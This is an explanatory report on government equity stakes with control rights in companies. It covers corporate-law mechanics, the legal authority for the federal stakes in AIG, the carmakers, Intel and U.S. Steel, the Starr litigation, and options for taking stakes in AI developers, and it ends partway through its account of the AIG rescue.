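# Government equity stakes with control rights in strategic technology firms

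## What shares, board seats and warrants give their holder

A government equity stake is a state's holding of shares in a company. Governments have taken such stakes to keep failing firms alive and, more recently, to hold on to industries they consider strategic. In the postwar United States, the federal government took them mainly in emergencies. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, it became the dominant owner of the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors, and took a smaller stake in Chrysler. In 2025 it began to take stakes outside any general crisis, in industries including chips and minerals. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts the federal money committed this way at about $10 billion, most of it in the chipmaker Intel.

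A 10 percent stake is, in principle, a claim to a tenth of a company's profits and assets. The influence that comes with it depends on company law and on the terms that the government and the company negotiate. A government can hold 10 percent of a company and have no influence on the business, or hold a single share and be able to stop a factory from closing.

### How a company makes decisions

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and lawyers usually explain it using Delaware's. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, does so because Delaware is a leading place for companies to incorporate. Each Delaware company has a charter (formally the certificate of incorporation), which it files with the state, and bylaws, which are its internal rules. Many of the rules below are defaults that a charter can change, so anyone negotiating a stake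 has to read the charter first.

Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year, at the annual meeting that section 211 of the Delaware Code requires. Together the directors form the board, which under section 141 manages the company or directs those who do. The board usually appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while the chief executive and other managers run everything else. Shareholders have no right to manage the business day to day, and according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, every state has an equivalent rule. Even someone who owns nearly all the shares has to work through the directors, and has no authority as a shareholder to cancel a product or give an engineer an order.

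A board acts by majority vote of the directors present, if enough attend. A nine-seat board needs five by default, so three votes can pass a decision when four directors are absent. A single director can argue and ask for documents, but cannot block anything alone unless the charter or bylaws allow it.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the company and its shareholders, whoever nominated them. If a ministry asks its nominee to support buying parts from a favored supplier at twice the market price, the nominee may vote for the purchase only if it serves the company. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully. A government's nominee is therefore fairly safe in supporting a decision the government wants if they can give an honest business reason for it, but not if they are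 simply following instructions.

Some investors settle for a board observer, who may attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. An observer might learn of a planned factory closure months before the public does but have no power to stop it.

### Kinds of shares, and promises attached to them

Common stock is the ordinary kind of share. Each share usually carries one vote, and its holders are paid last if the company fails. If a bankrupt company has $50 million left after paying its debts and owes preferred shareholders $50 million, the common shareholders get nothing.

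A company pays holders of preferred stock before it pays common shareholders. Preferred stock often carries no vote. Boeing's charter, for instance, gives preferred holders no vote except where the law or the terms of a particular issue grant one. But preferred status does not itself determine how much control holders have. Section 151 of the Delaware Code allows a company to write almost any terms it likes for a class of shares, including full votes or none, conversion into common stock, and rights that begin only when a stated event occurs. Under AIG's later share terms, preferred holders could elect two directors if the company failed to pay their dividends.

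Supervoting shares carry more than one vote each, and founders often hold them. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder owns 10 that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder's economic share, the fraction of the company's value they own, is 10 percent, but their voting share is 100 votes out of 190, or about 53 percent. A government that bought 51 of the other shares would own more than half of the company but cast only about 27 percent of the votes.

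A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The holder of a warrant for 25 shares at $20 can gain $250 if the market price reaches $30. If the company had 100 shares and issues those 25, somebody who owned 10 percent now owns 8 percent, a drop that investors call dilution. Some warrants can be used only after a specified event. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government can use its Intel warrants only if the company stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for customers. Until then the warrants carry no votes, but they make a sale of that business more costly to Intel's other shareholders.

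A golden share lets its holder veto named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it represents. U.S. Steel agreed to issue one to the federal government in 2025, when the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel bought the company. Fortune (2025) listed moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh among the decisions that need the president's consent.

Voting undertakings and covenants matter as much as the shares. In a voting undertaking, a shareholder agrees by contract to vote in a set way. The Commerce Department, for example, has to support the Intel board's nominees and recommendations, with some exceptions that protect the government's own interests. A covenant is a promise in a loan or purchase contract that restricts what the company may do, such as a ban on dividends until the borrower has repaid half the loan. A lender needs no shares to obtain this restriction, while a shareholder without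 a covenant would need enough votes to change the board.

### One hundred shares and nine seats

Consider a company with 100 common shares, one vote each, and nine directors who all stand for election every year. Its charter follows Delaware's defaults.

A holder of 10 of the 100 shares normally elects nobody. Each share carries one vote for each of the nine board seats, and the nine candidates with the most votes win, a system called plurality voting. The holder can give a favorite candidate only 10 votes, while the owners of the other 90 shares can give 90 votes to each of nine candidates of their own. A holder of 49 shares would also lose all nine seats, by 51 votes to 49, if the other owners voted together. A small holder gets a director only if other shareholders stay away or lend their support, or if the company agrees to give up a seat.

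A company's charter can adopt cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 214* explains that this is meant to let minority holders elect a director. If there are 100 shares and nine seats, a holder of ten shares can cast 90 votes for a single candidate, but the other 90 shares carry 810 votes, enough to give nine candidates 90 each and force a tie. A holder of 11 shares can cast 99 votes for one candidate, while the other shareholders can give nine opponents at most 89 each, so the holder wins one seat.

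Even without a director, the 10 shares give their holder some rights and influence. Any shareholder who shows a proper purpose can inspect certain records, including board minutes and the papers behind board decisions, though the company may redact what is unrelated to that purpose. The 10 votes can also decide a close contest. If the holder has promised to vote with the board, this "passive" stake strengthens the sitting directors. To pass a merger that needs 51 votes, the board then needs only 41 of the other 90. Shareholders pressing a proposal that the board opposes need 51 of those 90 if everyone votes. Intel warned its investors that the government's promise to vote with the board reduces the other shareholders' influence.

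A holder of 51 shares has a controlling stake, meaning enough votes to choose most of the board. Under plurality voting, it can fill all nine seats. The holder can also remove directors without giving a reason, and can do so between annual meetings by signing a written consent, unless the charter forbids it. A staggered board slows this down. If only three of the nine seats come up each year, the holder needs two annual meetings to get a majority, and by default can remove directors in the meantime only for cause. If all nine seats were elected at once by cumulative voting, the 51 shares would win only five.

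Even so, the holder of 51 shares cannot do everything by vote alone. Under section 251 of the Delaware Code, the board generally has to approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. Under section 271, a sale of substantially all the company's assets needs approval from both the board and a majority of the shares. In practice, the holder would elect directors who favor the deal, but those directors also owe a fiduciary duty to the holders of the other 49 shares.

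Going from 51 of a company's 100 shares to 80 adds only limited control. The larger stake meets higher voting thresholds that the charter or bylaws may set, such as two-thirds. It also protects against dilution. A holder of 51 loses the majority once the company issues two new shares to other people, while a holder of 80 keeps it until the company has issued sixty. But a parent corporation needs 90 percent to absorb a subsidiary by the shortcut in section 253 of the Delaware Code (2025), and dissolving the company without the directors' agreement requires the written consent of every voting shareholder.

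A shareholder with 51 or 80 percent faces a further restraint because it controls the company. When a controlling shareholder does business with the company, a court can undo the deal or award damages unless disinterested directors or shareholders approved it, or its terms were fair. It's less clear how well this works against a government, which makes laws and has legal defenses that private owners lack. After the 2008 rescues, Kahan and Rock examined in *When the Government Is the Controlling Shareholder* how far federal public law replaces the private rules that are no longer effective.

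### Four sources of state influence

A government can influence a company through votes, board seats and contract rights. It can also have leverage as a lender, customer or regulator without owning any of the company. Most deals combine several of these, so it is easy to credit the shares with influence that came from another source.

A shareholder's voting power depends on its share of the votes and applies only to matters put to shareholders, most importantly the choice of directors. A government may also choose to vote sparingly. After the 2008 rescues, the US Treasury planned to vote only on core governance questions, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

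Shareholders can elect directors, but a charter can also reserve a board seat for one class of shares, however few shares are in that class. The U.S. Steel golden share includes such a seat, which Trump (2025) gave to a Commerce Department lawyer in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*. A director has a broader right to company records than a shareholder does and hears about decisions before the board makes them, but also takes on a fiduciary duty.

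Contract rights include covenants, warrants and rights to information. Golden share vetoes also belong here, even though they sit in the charter, because their force comes from negotiated wording rather than the number of votes held. Such rights can be very strong on the subjects they name and useless on others. A contract can also reduce the holder's influence. Intel announced that the government's stake comes with no board seat and no special governance or information rights, and the government's voting undertaking limits most of its remaining influence.

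Government leverage over a company is hardest to measure when it does not come from ownership, because no share certificate records it. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the federal government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The government owned no stake in either company, but it could allow or forbid the exports. It keeps this kind of power when it does own shares. Intel listed the government's authority over laws and regulations among the risks of having it as a shareholder. CSIS sees a conflict of interest when the government owns part of a company and also sets export controls for the whole industry.

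The 2008 rescues show that a government can influence companies without relying on votes. A later GAO review of the companies that received exceptional aid found that federal holdings ranged from preferred shares with almost no voting rights, at Bank of America, to voting common shares at the carmakers. The government required all of them to change their governance and executive pay. Of the 92 directors serving at these companies at the time of the review, 73 had joined since November 2008. Votes can explain some of that turnover, but the government's leverage over Bank of America came from having supplied the money.

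### Five federal stakes

The stake sizes in the table below measure different things. AIG's figure is a share of the votes, which were attached to preferred stock; the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* describes the trust that held the stock for the Treasury. The carmakers' figures, from GAO's November 2009 audit, are shares of equity. The Treasury initially chose the directors of the reorganized General Motors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). Intel's percentage is fully diluted, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025), meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue. A percentage would be meaningless for U.S. Steel, because S&P Global reported that the stake is a single share of a class that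 does not trade.

| Company | Year | Size of stake | Main right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 2008–09 | About 77.9 percent of votes | Control of board elections, through a trust |
| General Motors | 2009 | 60.8 percent, plus $2.1 billion of preferred stock | Choice of the first board |
| Chrysler | 2009 | 9.85 percent | Votes as a minority owner |
| Intel | 2025 | 9.9 percent, fully diluted | Votes, mostly tied to the board's recommendations |
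| U.S. Steel | 2025 | One preferred share | Vetoes over named decisions |

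## Finding the legal authority and the money

No general statute allows the federal government to buy shares in companies. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it and can spend only money Congress has made available, so officials have had to find a law to support each stake. They relied on laws that Congress had written mainly for loans (AIG), bad mortgages (the carmakers) and factory grants (Intel).

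### Four questions before a term sheet

In *Evaluating a new tool*, Datta says an agency should answer four questions before it drafts a term sheet, the short list of a deal's main terms from which negotiations usually start. Does the agency have a defensible legal authority? What purpose would the shares serve? Could another tool, such as a loan or a promise to buy the company's output, work better? How will the government get out? Datta wrote the test for Employ America, an economic policy group, and supports government equity in some cases.

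The government should choose the instrument that fits its purpose. A company building an unproven kind of plant may go ten years without enough revenue to pay interest, and selling shares to the government gives it money with no repayment schedule. If the aim is to reward taxpayers for risky lending, a warrant attached to the loan is enough. Congress insisted on warrants when it rescued Chrysler in 1980, and the government made about $300 million from them. If officials only want the power to block a particular decision, a golden share may be enough.

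The government's stake in Intel does poorly on two criteria, its purpose and the available alternatives. The CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, was supposed to offset the higher cost of making chips in the United States. Datta argues that buying shares does not address that cost, and that Intel could easily sell shares to private investors. The government intervened because of Intel's foundry business, which manufactures chips and lost more than $10 billion in 2025. But its return depends on the value of the whole company, which comes mostly from designing chips. A decision that helps the foundry could therefore lower the value of the government's shares.

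### The statutes behind AIG, the carmakers and Intel

For AIG, officials relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1932. As it stood in 2008, the section let the Federal Reserve Board, in "unusual and exigent circumstances," authorize a regional Reserve Bank to lend to any individual, partnership or corporation that could offer security and could not borrow enough elsewhere. At least five Board members had to agree, and the Board could attach limitations and restrictions to the loan. The section did not mention shares, but the New York Fed asked for 79.9 percent of AIG in return for an $85 billion loan.

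Congress closed this route for single companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A Reserve Bank can now make section 13(3) loans only through a program with broad-based eligibility, and a program created to help one specific company avoid bankruptcy does not qualify. The Treasury secretary must also approve the program. The Fed could still support a whole market in a crisis, but it could not repeat the AIG loan for one failing chipmaker or AI developer. The amendment did not settle whether the Fed may ask for shares from borrowers in a broad program.

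For the carmakers, the Treasury used the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress created in October 2008 to buy troubled assets from financial institutions. This law did deal with equity. Its definition of a troubled asset included any financial instrument that the Treasury secretary considered necessary to buy for financial stability. It also generally required the Treasury to take warrants or senior debt from the companies it helped.

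The legal weakness was that a carmaker might not count as a financial institution. The law's definition began with "any institution" and gave banks and insurers as examples. The Treasury read it broadly after a separate rescue bill for the carmakers failed in the Senate. Indiana pension funds that held Chrysler debt challenged this reading. A federal appeals court held that they lacked standing to bring the claim, and the Supreme Court later vacated the decision as moot. The Treasury's authority to make new TARP commitments ended in October 2010.

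The government paid for its stake in Intel with money it had already promised the company: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but has no clause on buying shares. Datta suggests that the Commerce Department could be relying on the law's list of additional powers, which lets it require payments from recipients as a condition of support and "enter into other transactions as may be necessary." Such general wording is a weak basis for taking shares, especially as Intel had won its grants before anyone asked for them.

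### Starr v. United States

AIG's shareholders brought the fullest court test of such a demand. Maurice Greenberg, a former chief executive of AIG, controlled Starr International, one of the insurer's largest shareholders. Starr sued the United States in November 2011, and about 275,000 other shareholders later joined.

Starr made two alternative claims. The first was that section 13(3) did not allow the government to demand the shares, so the demand was an illegal exaction, meaning that officials had taken property without the authority to do so. The second was that, even if the section did allow it, the government had taken private property for public use and owed just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Starr put the damages at more than $40 billion.

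In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Wheeler (2015) held after a 37-day trial that the government's demand for ownership was an illegal exaction. The Federal Reserve Act provided for an interest rate as the price of an emergency loan. The government pointed to the Board's power to attach restrictions and to the Reserve Banks' "incidental powers" to carry on banking. Wheeler answered that an incidental power can help an agency do what Congress has authorized, such as lending, but cannot add a separate power to own the borrower. The Fed had never demanded ownership from any other borrower under section 13(3). Wheeler also quoted an email in which a lawyer at the New York Fed's outside law firm wrote, the day after the rescue, that the government was "on thin ice and they know it."

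Wheeler also cited the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which allows an agency to acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if Congress has specifically authorized it. Wheeler read the law as barring a controlling stake that turns a company into an arm of the government. That probably would not rule out a passive 10 percent stake, but it might well rule out buying 51 percent to direct a company's work. The government could argue, though, that a company still serving ordinary customers is not acting as an agency.

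The government also argued that AIG's board had agreed to the terms. Wheeler held that consent is no defense to an illegal exaction, and relied on a 1960 case in which maritime officials approved the sale of two ships on condition that the owner pay $20,000. The owner agreed and paid, but no law authorized the officials to charge for their approval. By the same reasoning, the Fed could refuse to lend to AIG, but if it chose to lend, it could ask only for what the law allowed. Wheeler also held that putting the shares in a trust did not make the Fed's demand for them lawful.

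The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) disputed this reading in a brief to the appeals court. It pointed out that the act never makes interest the only permitted price of a loan, and that Wheeler's rule would also forbid ordinary lending fees. AIG's loan was the largest rescue loan in history and went to a company the Fed had never supervised, so the bank argued that officials needed room to set terms that matched the risk. The point about fees is a good one, since the loan carried several and Wheeler struck down none. Still, a fee is closer to interest than ownership is, and the government kept its AIG shares after AIG repaid the loan.

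Although Starr won on the law, Wheeler awarded it nothing. Starr had to show that shareholders were financially worse off than they would have been if the government had not acted. Wheeler found that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would most likely have been worth nothing. Instead, the shareholders kept about a fifth of a company that survived. Starr based its claim on AIG's closing price of $3.31 on September 24, 2008, but that price was higher because the government had already promised $85 billion. Wheeler put the government's proceeds from the shares at about $22.7 billion, but Starr had not asked the court to award it that money.

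The result depends on what "if the government had not acted" means. Wheeler took it to mean no loan at all. If he had taken it to mean the same loan without the demand for shares, the existing shareholders would have kept all of a rescued AIG in that scenario, and he would have found that the demand caused them a large loss. Wheeler was uneasy about the outcome because it lets the government impose almost any terms on a company it saves from bankruptcy without paying damages.

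The appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017 without deciding whether the demand was lawful. Chief Judge Prost (2017), in *Starr International Company v. United States*, reasoned that when a company issues new shares for too little, the company suffers the injury, and each shareholder bears a proportional part of it. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue. Starr argued that shareholders could sue directly because the government had controlled AIG during the negotiations. The court was willing to assume that the government had overwhelming leverage, but held that an outsider's take-it-or-leave-it offer does not amount to control of the company. The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal in 2018.

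No higher court has therefore decided whether section 13(3), as it stood in 2008, allowed the Fed to demand shares. Prost noted that Judge Wallach, in a separate opinion, took the view that the section did not prohibit it. The appeals court also left open how to measure damages, and whether the Constitution limits the government's power to ask for shares in return for a benefit it is free to withhold. Wheeler's ruling on the demand no longer has legal force, although other judges may still find its reasoning persuasive.

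### The dispute over the stakes taken since 2025

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 federal equity or similar deals worth about $26.7 billion. Commerce handled 17, the Defense Department seven, the Development Finance Corporation (DFC) six and the Energy Department two. The total exceeds 30, presumably because some deals involved two agencies. Of the four, only the DFC has clear statutory authority to own equity, and Congress designed that authority in 2018 for development projects abroad. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that the number of companies involved had reached 40 by November 2026.

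The Defense Department has never publicly set out its legal basis in full. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, reconstructed the likely arguments and found them weak. One rests on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources and developing production capacity. The law counts services as an industrial resource and defines services to include any effort needed for production. If raising capital is such an effort, buying a company's shares could count as buying a service from it.

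The first problem with this argument is procedural. The president must personally determine that there is a shortfall industry cannot be expected to fix in time, and must notify Congress. Spending above $50 million also needs prior authorization from Congress. The president can waive these requirements, but Press found no sign of a notice or a waiver, although all the stakes were above $50 million. The law's history also weakens the department's argument. The original act dealt with requisitioning property in a separate title, which lapsed in 1953. Press argues that much of that title would have been pointless if "make provision" already covered acquiring interests in companies.

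The department has also cited its Industrial Base Fund, for which Congress appropriated more than $8 billion in 2025, partly for "investments" in critical minerals and rocket motors. But in December 2025 Congress listed the ways the department may spend the fund's money, and buying equity was not among them. Perhaps most telling, the White House budget office had earlier asked Congress to give the department express power to take equity stakes, and Congress did not grant it.

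Other writers are less skeptical. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* argues that some agencies have strong legal grounds to request ownership rights in return for financial help, and notes that many of the recent stakes are warrants attached to ordinary loans. Datta also thinks a duty to protect taxpayers can imply a power to attach warrants to a loan. That argument is easier to make for a warrant that compensates the government for lending risk than for a purchase of common stock without a loan.

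Few people can challenge these investments in court. A company that has just received government money has little reason to sue, and Press notes that existing case law makes it hard for most outsiders to do so. A competitor might be able to sue when the department owns part of a company it also buys from. In January 2026, for instance, the department announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, a supplier of rocket motors. A rival that lost a contract to L3Harris could argue that the department had a financial interest in choosing L3Harris. No court has yet ruled on such a claim.

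In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department over the government's stake. According to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026), the suit alleges that the board approved an unlawful contract that gave away $11 billion of stock for no meaningful consideration. Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, which avoids the mistake that caused Starr's appeal to fail. But Delaware law normally lets the board decide whether to bring such claims, so a shareholder must show that the directors wrongly refused to sue or could not judge the matter impartially.

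Commerce moved the case to federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026), and a hearing is due on December 10, 2026. Intel's notes of a call, included in the case documents, record a Commerce lawyer warning the company against thinking "that this is a negotiation" (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. If the court followed Wheeler's reasoning, Intel's consent would not validate a demand that Commerce had no authority to make. The government would also find it harder to use the argument that reduced Starr's damages to zero, unless it could show that Intel's shares would have been worthless without the deal.

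Congress could settle much of this with legislation. A defense bill that the Senate passed for fiscal year 2027 would place equity authority in the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, limit the amounts and fields of investment, and ban the use of the Industrial Base Fund for stakes. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) reported that Warren Davidson introduced a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act and write the practice of taking equity stakes into law. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), former assistant defense secretary Taylor-Kale welcomed the Intel suit because it was doing what Congress seemed unable to do.

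### Where the money comes from

An agency needs money to buy shares as well as the authority to own them. The New York Fed lent to AIG from its own resources, which do not depend on annual appropriations, and the Intel deal used grants that Congress had already funded. An agency with no such funds needs an appropriation that covers equity.

Federal budget rules make buying shares expensive for an agency. When an agency makes a loan, the budget records roughly what the government expects to lose on it. A $100 million loan with an expected loss of $10 million costs about $10 million of budget authority. Datta explains that the rules treat a share purchase like a grant, so $100 million of shares costs the full $100 million, even if the government expects to sell them at a profit. Any proceeds normally go to the Treasury, and the agency cannot reinvest them unless Congress allows it.

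The same rules make gains hard to see. Roytburg found that the Intel stake had risen from $8.9 billion to $42 billion without the increase appearing in any budget document. The stakes taken since 2025 also have no equivalent to TARP's special inspector general, congressional oversight panel and regular GAO audits.

### Buying shares in an AI developer

If the government buys shares from willing sellers at a fair price, nobody has a claim for compensation. The difficulty is finding a statute that authorizes the purchase. The DFC's power to buy equity is meant for projects abroad, and the CHIPS Act clause applies to companies that receive chip subsidies. To use the Defense Production Act, the president would have to find that American industry could not reasonably be expected to provide the needed AI capability in time. That finding would be hard to defend because the Congressional Research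 Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives a projection of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States in 2026.

A legally secure purchase would need a new law that names the agency, permits it to buy voting shares in AI companies and provides the money. Because of the Government Corporation Control Act, the law should expressly authorize a controlling stake if the government wants one. A tenth of a developer worth $500 billion would cost $50 billion, nearly twice the value of all the deals that Roytburg counted.

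The policy objection is that a developer able to raise private money does not need the government's. Datta and Press would both reserve equity for cases where other tools fall short. A government whose aim was to inspect models or veto certain decisions would have to explain why it needed to buy a tenth of the company rather than regulate it or negotiate a contract.

### Accepting shares as a gift

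A donation, which OpenAI has raised as a possibility, would avoid the purchase price but would still need a statute, because agencies generally cannot accept gifts without authority from Congress. Some agencies already have that authority. The Commerce secretary may accept property that helps the department's work, though Congress probably did not have voting shares in a major technology company in mind. The Treasury may accept gifts of intangible property to reduce the national debt, but only if it sells the property, so this law would be of little use to a government that wanted to keep the voting rights.

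The other problem is whether the gift is voluntary. Suppose an AI developer gives the government 5 percent of its shares while waiting for an export license. If officials had asked for the shares, the case would look much like that of the shipowner who paid $20,000 for permission to sell two ships. On Wheeler's reasoning, the company's agreement would not make the demand lawful. An offer the company made on its own initiative, with no government decision pending, would be much safer.

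Delaware law allows corporations to make donations for the public welfare, but the directors' fiduciary duty would still require them to have a business reason for giving away part of the company. If that reason seemed weak, a shareholder could bring a suit like Paisner's.

### Compelling a transfer

The president would need authority from Congress to order a developer to hand over shares. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without such authority, and the part of the Defense Production Act that let the president requisition property has since lapsed. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to compel a transfer. One such proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill S. 4825, would require certain AI companies to transfer a 50 percent stake to a public fund.

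An act of Congress would answer the objection that officials lacked authority, but shares are property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. In 2015, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. An AI developer could argue that shares deserve the same protection. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies covered by the Sanders bill, or their shareholders, may challenge it as unconstitutional.

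Supporters could describe the transfer as a tax paid in shares, since courts rarely treat taxes as takings. It is unclear whether judges would accept that description for a one-time levy of half the ownership of a few companies.

The form of the transfer would affect who could sue. The appeals court in Starr distinguished between a company issuing new shares, which dilutes all shareholders equally, and the government taking existing shares from their owners. If an act ordered developers to issue new stock, the claim would probably belong to the companies, and their boards could drop it. If the act took existing shares, each shareholder would have a claim. In either case, a healthy developer's shares would have had value without the government's intervention, so a court could not easily repeat Wheeler's finding of zero damages. Full compensation for half of a company worth $500 billion could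 be about $250 billion, roughly what the government would have paid to buy the shares.

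## Taking control through a rescue loan: AIG

The federal government took control of AIG in September 2008, but AIG did not issue the government's shares until March 2009. In between, officials replaced the chief executive, put their own staff in AIG's offices and took over its negotiations with major banks. They could do this because AIG needed their money. The shares mattered later, when the government wanted to fill the board and profit from the company's recovery.

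### Why AIG ran out of cash

AIG once had more than $1 trillion in assets, and its international insurance businesses were still profitable in 2008. Its trouble came from two side businesses that depended on American mortgages.

A subsidiary called AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular debt goes unpaid. Many of AIG's swaps covered securities built from home loans. AIG could lose cash on them long before any default, because it had to hand over collateral whenever the securities fell in value or a rating agency lowered AIG's credit rating. A downgrade would cost AIG billions of dollars and make another downgrade more likely.

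AIG also lent out its insurance companies' securities and took cash from the borrowers as collateral. It invested this cash in mortgage securities that matured in about five years on average, although the borrowers could ask for their money back within days. Wheeler found that 84 percent of the cash was in subprime or similarly risky mortgages by September 2008.

On Friday, September 12, AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, told the New York Fed that the company needed between $13 billion and $18 billion. The estimate rose to $45 billion on Sunday and at least $75 billion on Monday. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early that Monday, and other lenders held on to their cash. In the afternoon, three rating agencies downgraded AIG. The downgrades triggered $20 billion in collateral calls and related payments, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and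 the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor TARP.

At the New York Fed's request, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs tried to arrange a private loan. They drafted terms for $75 billion but gave up by Tuesday morning. They could not tell how much AIG needed, and banks wanted to keep their own cash. Some bankers also thought AIG needed more than its assets were worth. The New York Fed considered AIG solvent and only short of cash.

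### The $85 billion loan

The New York Fed took the bankers' terms, added $10 billion as a cushion and made AIG an offer on Tuesday, September 16. The loan was for two years, and AIG pledged nearly everything it owned as collateral, including its shares in its insurance companies. That afternoon, security staff from the New York Fed collected stock certificates worth billions of dollars from AIG's headquarters and carried them back on foot.

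The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark for the rates banks charge each other. The terms set a 3.5 percent floor for LIBOR, so AIG would pay at least 12 percent. Wheeler noted that the government offered other troubled firms, such as Citibank and Morgan Stanley, loans at 3.25 to 3.5 percent. The terms the Fed's board approved also charged AIG 8.5 percent on any part of the $85 billion it did not borrow.

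The loan's covenants required AIG to keep a minimum amount of cash available and to get the New York Fed's approval for certain major decisions that might reduce its ability to repay. AIG also had to work toward a board of directors satisfactory to the future holder of the government's shares, and it had to pay for the advisers the New York Fed hired to monitor it.

In return for the loan, the government wanted 79.9 percent of the company and Willumstad's resignation. Officials later said that the private lenders had asked for the same percentage, and that taxpayers should get terms as good as theirs. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, gave Willumstad about two hours to persuade AIG's board. The directors expected shareholders to get nothing in a bankruptcy, and 11 of the 12 voted for the loan. AIG borrowed $14 billion that night.

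### Preferred stock that voted like common stock

The Fed's board had approved warrants for the 79.9 percent stake. To use them, the government would have had to pay about $30 billion, or $2.50 for each of 12 billion new shares, and the warrants would have carried no votes until then. Over the next few days, the New York Fed's lawyers replaced them with convertible preferred stock, which required no such payment and carried votes as soon as AIG issued it. The lawyers also wanted to keep the decision from AIG's shareholders. In an email Wheeler quoted, one lawyer called avoiding a shareholder vote the government didn't control "a primary goal."

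AIG's directors received the new proposal on the evening of September 21 and approved it that night. The Fed's board never voted on the change.

Under the agreement, AIG would issue 100,000 preferred shares for $500,000, which the New York Fed paid by forgiving that much of the loan. The shares voted together with the common stock as if they had already been converted into 79.9 percent of it, which gave their holder about 398 votes for every 100 that the other shareholders could cast. The holder was also entitled to a matching share of any dividends, but could not convert the preferred shares into common stock until AIG had repaid the loan and the credit line had ended.

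### Staying under 80 percent

The government stopped just short of 80 percent for accounting reasons. Under push-down accounting, a company acquired almost entirely by one owner may have to restate its assets and debts based on the price the owner paid. The rules required this at 95 percent ownership, allowed it between 80 and 95 percent, and prohibited it below 80. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that a restatement could have significantly changed AIG's reported equity and financial ratios, which would have been dangerous for a company that depended on its credit rating.

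*The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, Yale New Bagehot's case study of the government's stake, gives a related reason for stopping at 79.9 percent. At 80 percent, the government would have had to include AIG in its own accounts. It gave up almost no power by stopping there, because a holder with 79.9 percent of the votes can already elect the whole board.

The limit soon became a problem. AIG had borrowed about $61 billion by the end of September and was about to report a quarterly loss of $24.5 billion. To prevent another downgrade, the Treasury agreed in November to buy $40 billion of a new class of preferred stock with TARP money. It also took a warrant for 2 percent of AIG's common stock, which would have raised the government's potential ownership from 79.9 to 81.9 percent. Officials therefore reduced the stake carried by the earlier preferred stock to 77.9 percent,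 keeping the total at 79.9 percent.

In April 2009 the Treasury promised AIG up to $29.8 billion more but took warrants for only 3,000 shares. TARP generally required the Treasury to take warrants, but the 80 percent limit presumably left room for very few.

The November deal also made the original loan much cheaper. AIG used the Treasury's $40 billion to pay down its debt to the New York Fed, and the New York Fed cut the interest rate by 5.5 percentage points and extended the loan from two years to five. Sarah Dahlgren, who led the New York Fed's team at AIG, had come to see the first terms as too onerous and counterproductive. The New York Fed was acting for a government that was about to own most of AIG, so nearly 80 cents of every dollar AIG paid in interest came, in effect, out of the government's own share of the company.

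### The trust that held the shares

In September 2008, officials doubted that either the Fed or the Treasury had the legal authority to hold AIG's voting shares. That authority later became an issue in *Starr v. United States*. Officials also worried about a conflict of interest if the Fed was both AIG's lender and its owner. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, suggested putting the shares in a trust, whose trustees would manage them for the Treasury's benefit.

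The New York Fed created the trust on January 16, 2009, and chose three trustees after consulting the Treasury:

- Chester Feldberg had chaired Barclays Americas, part of a British bank, and had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years.
- Jill Considine had chaired the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which processes securities trades, and had spent six years on the New York Fed's board.
- Douglas Foshee ran the energy company El Paso and chaired the board of the Dallas Fed's Houston branch.

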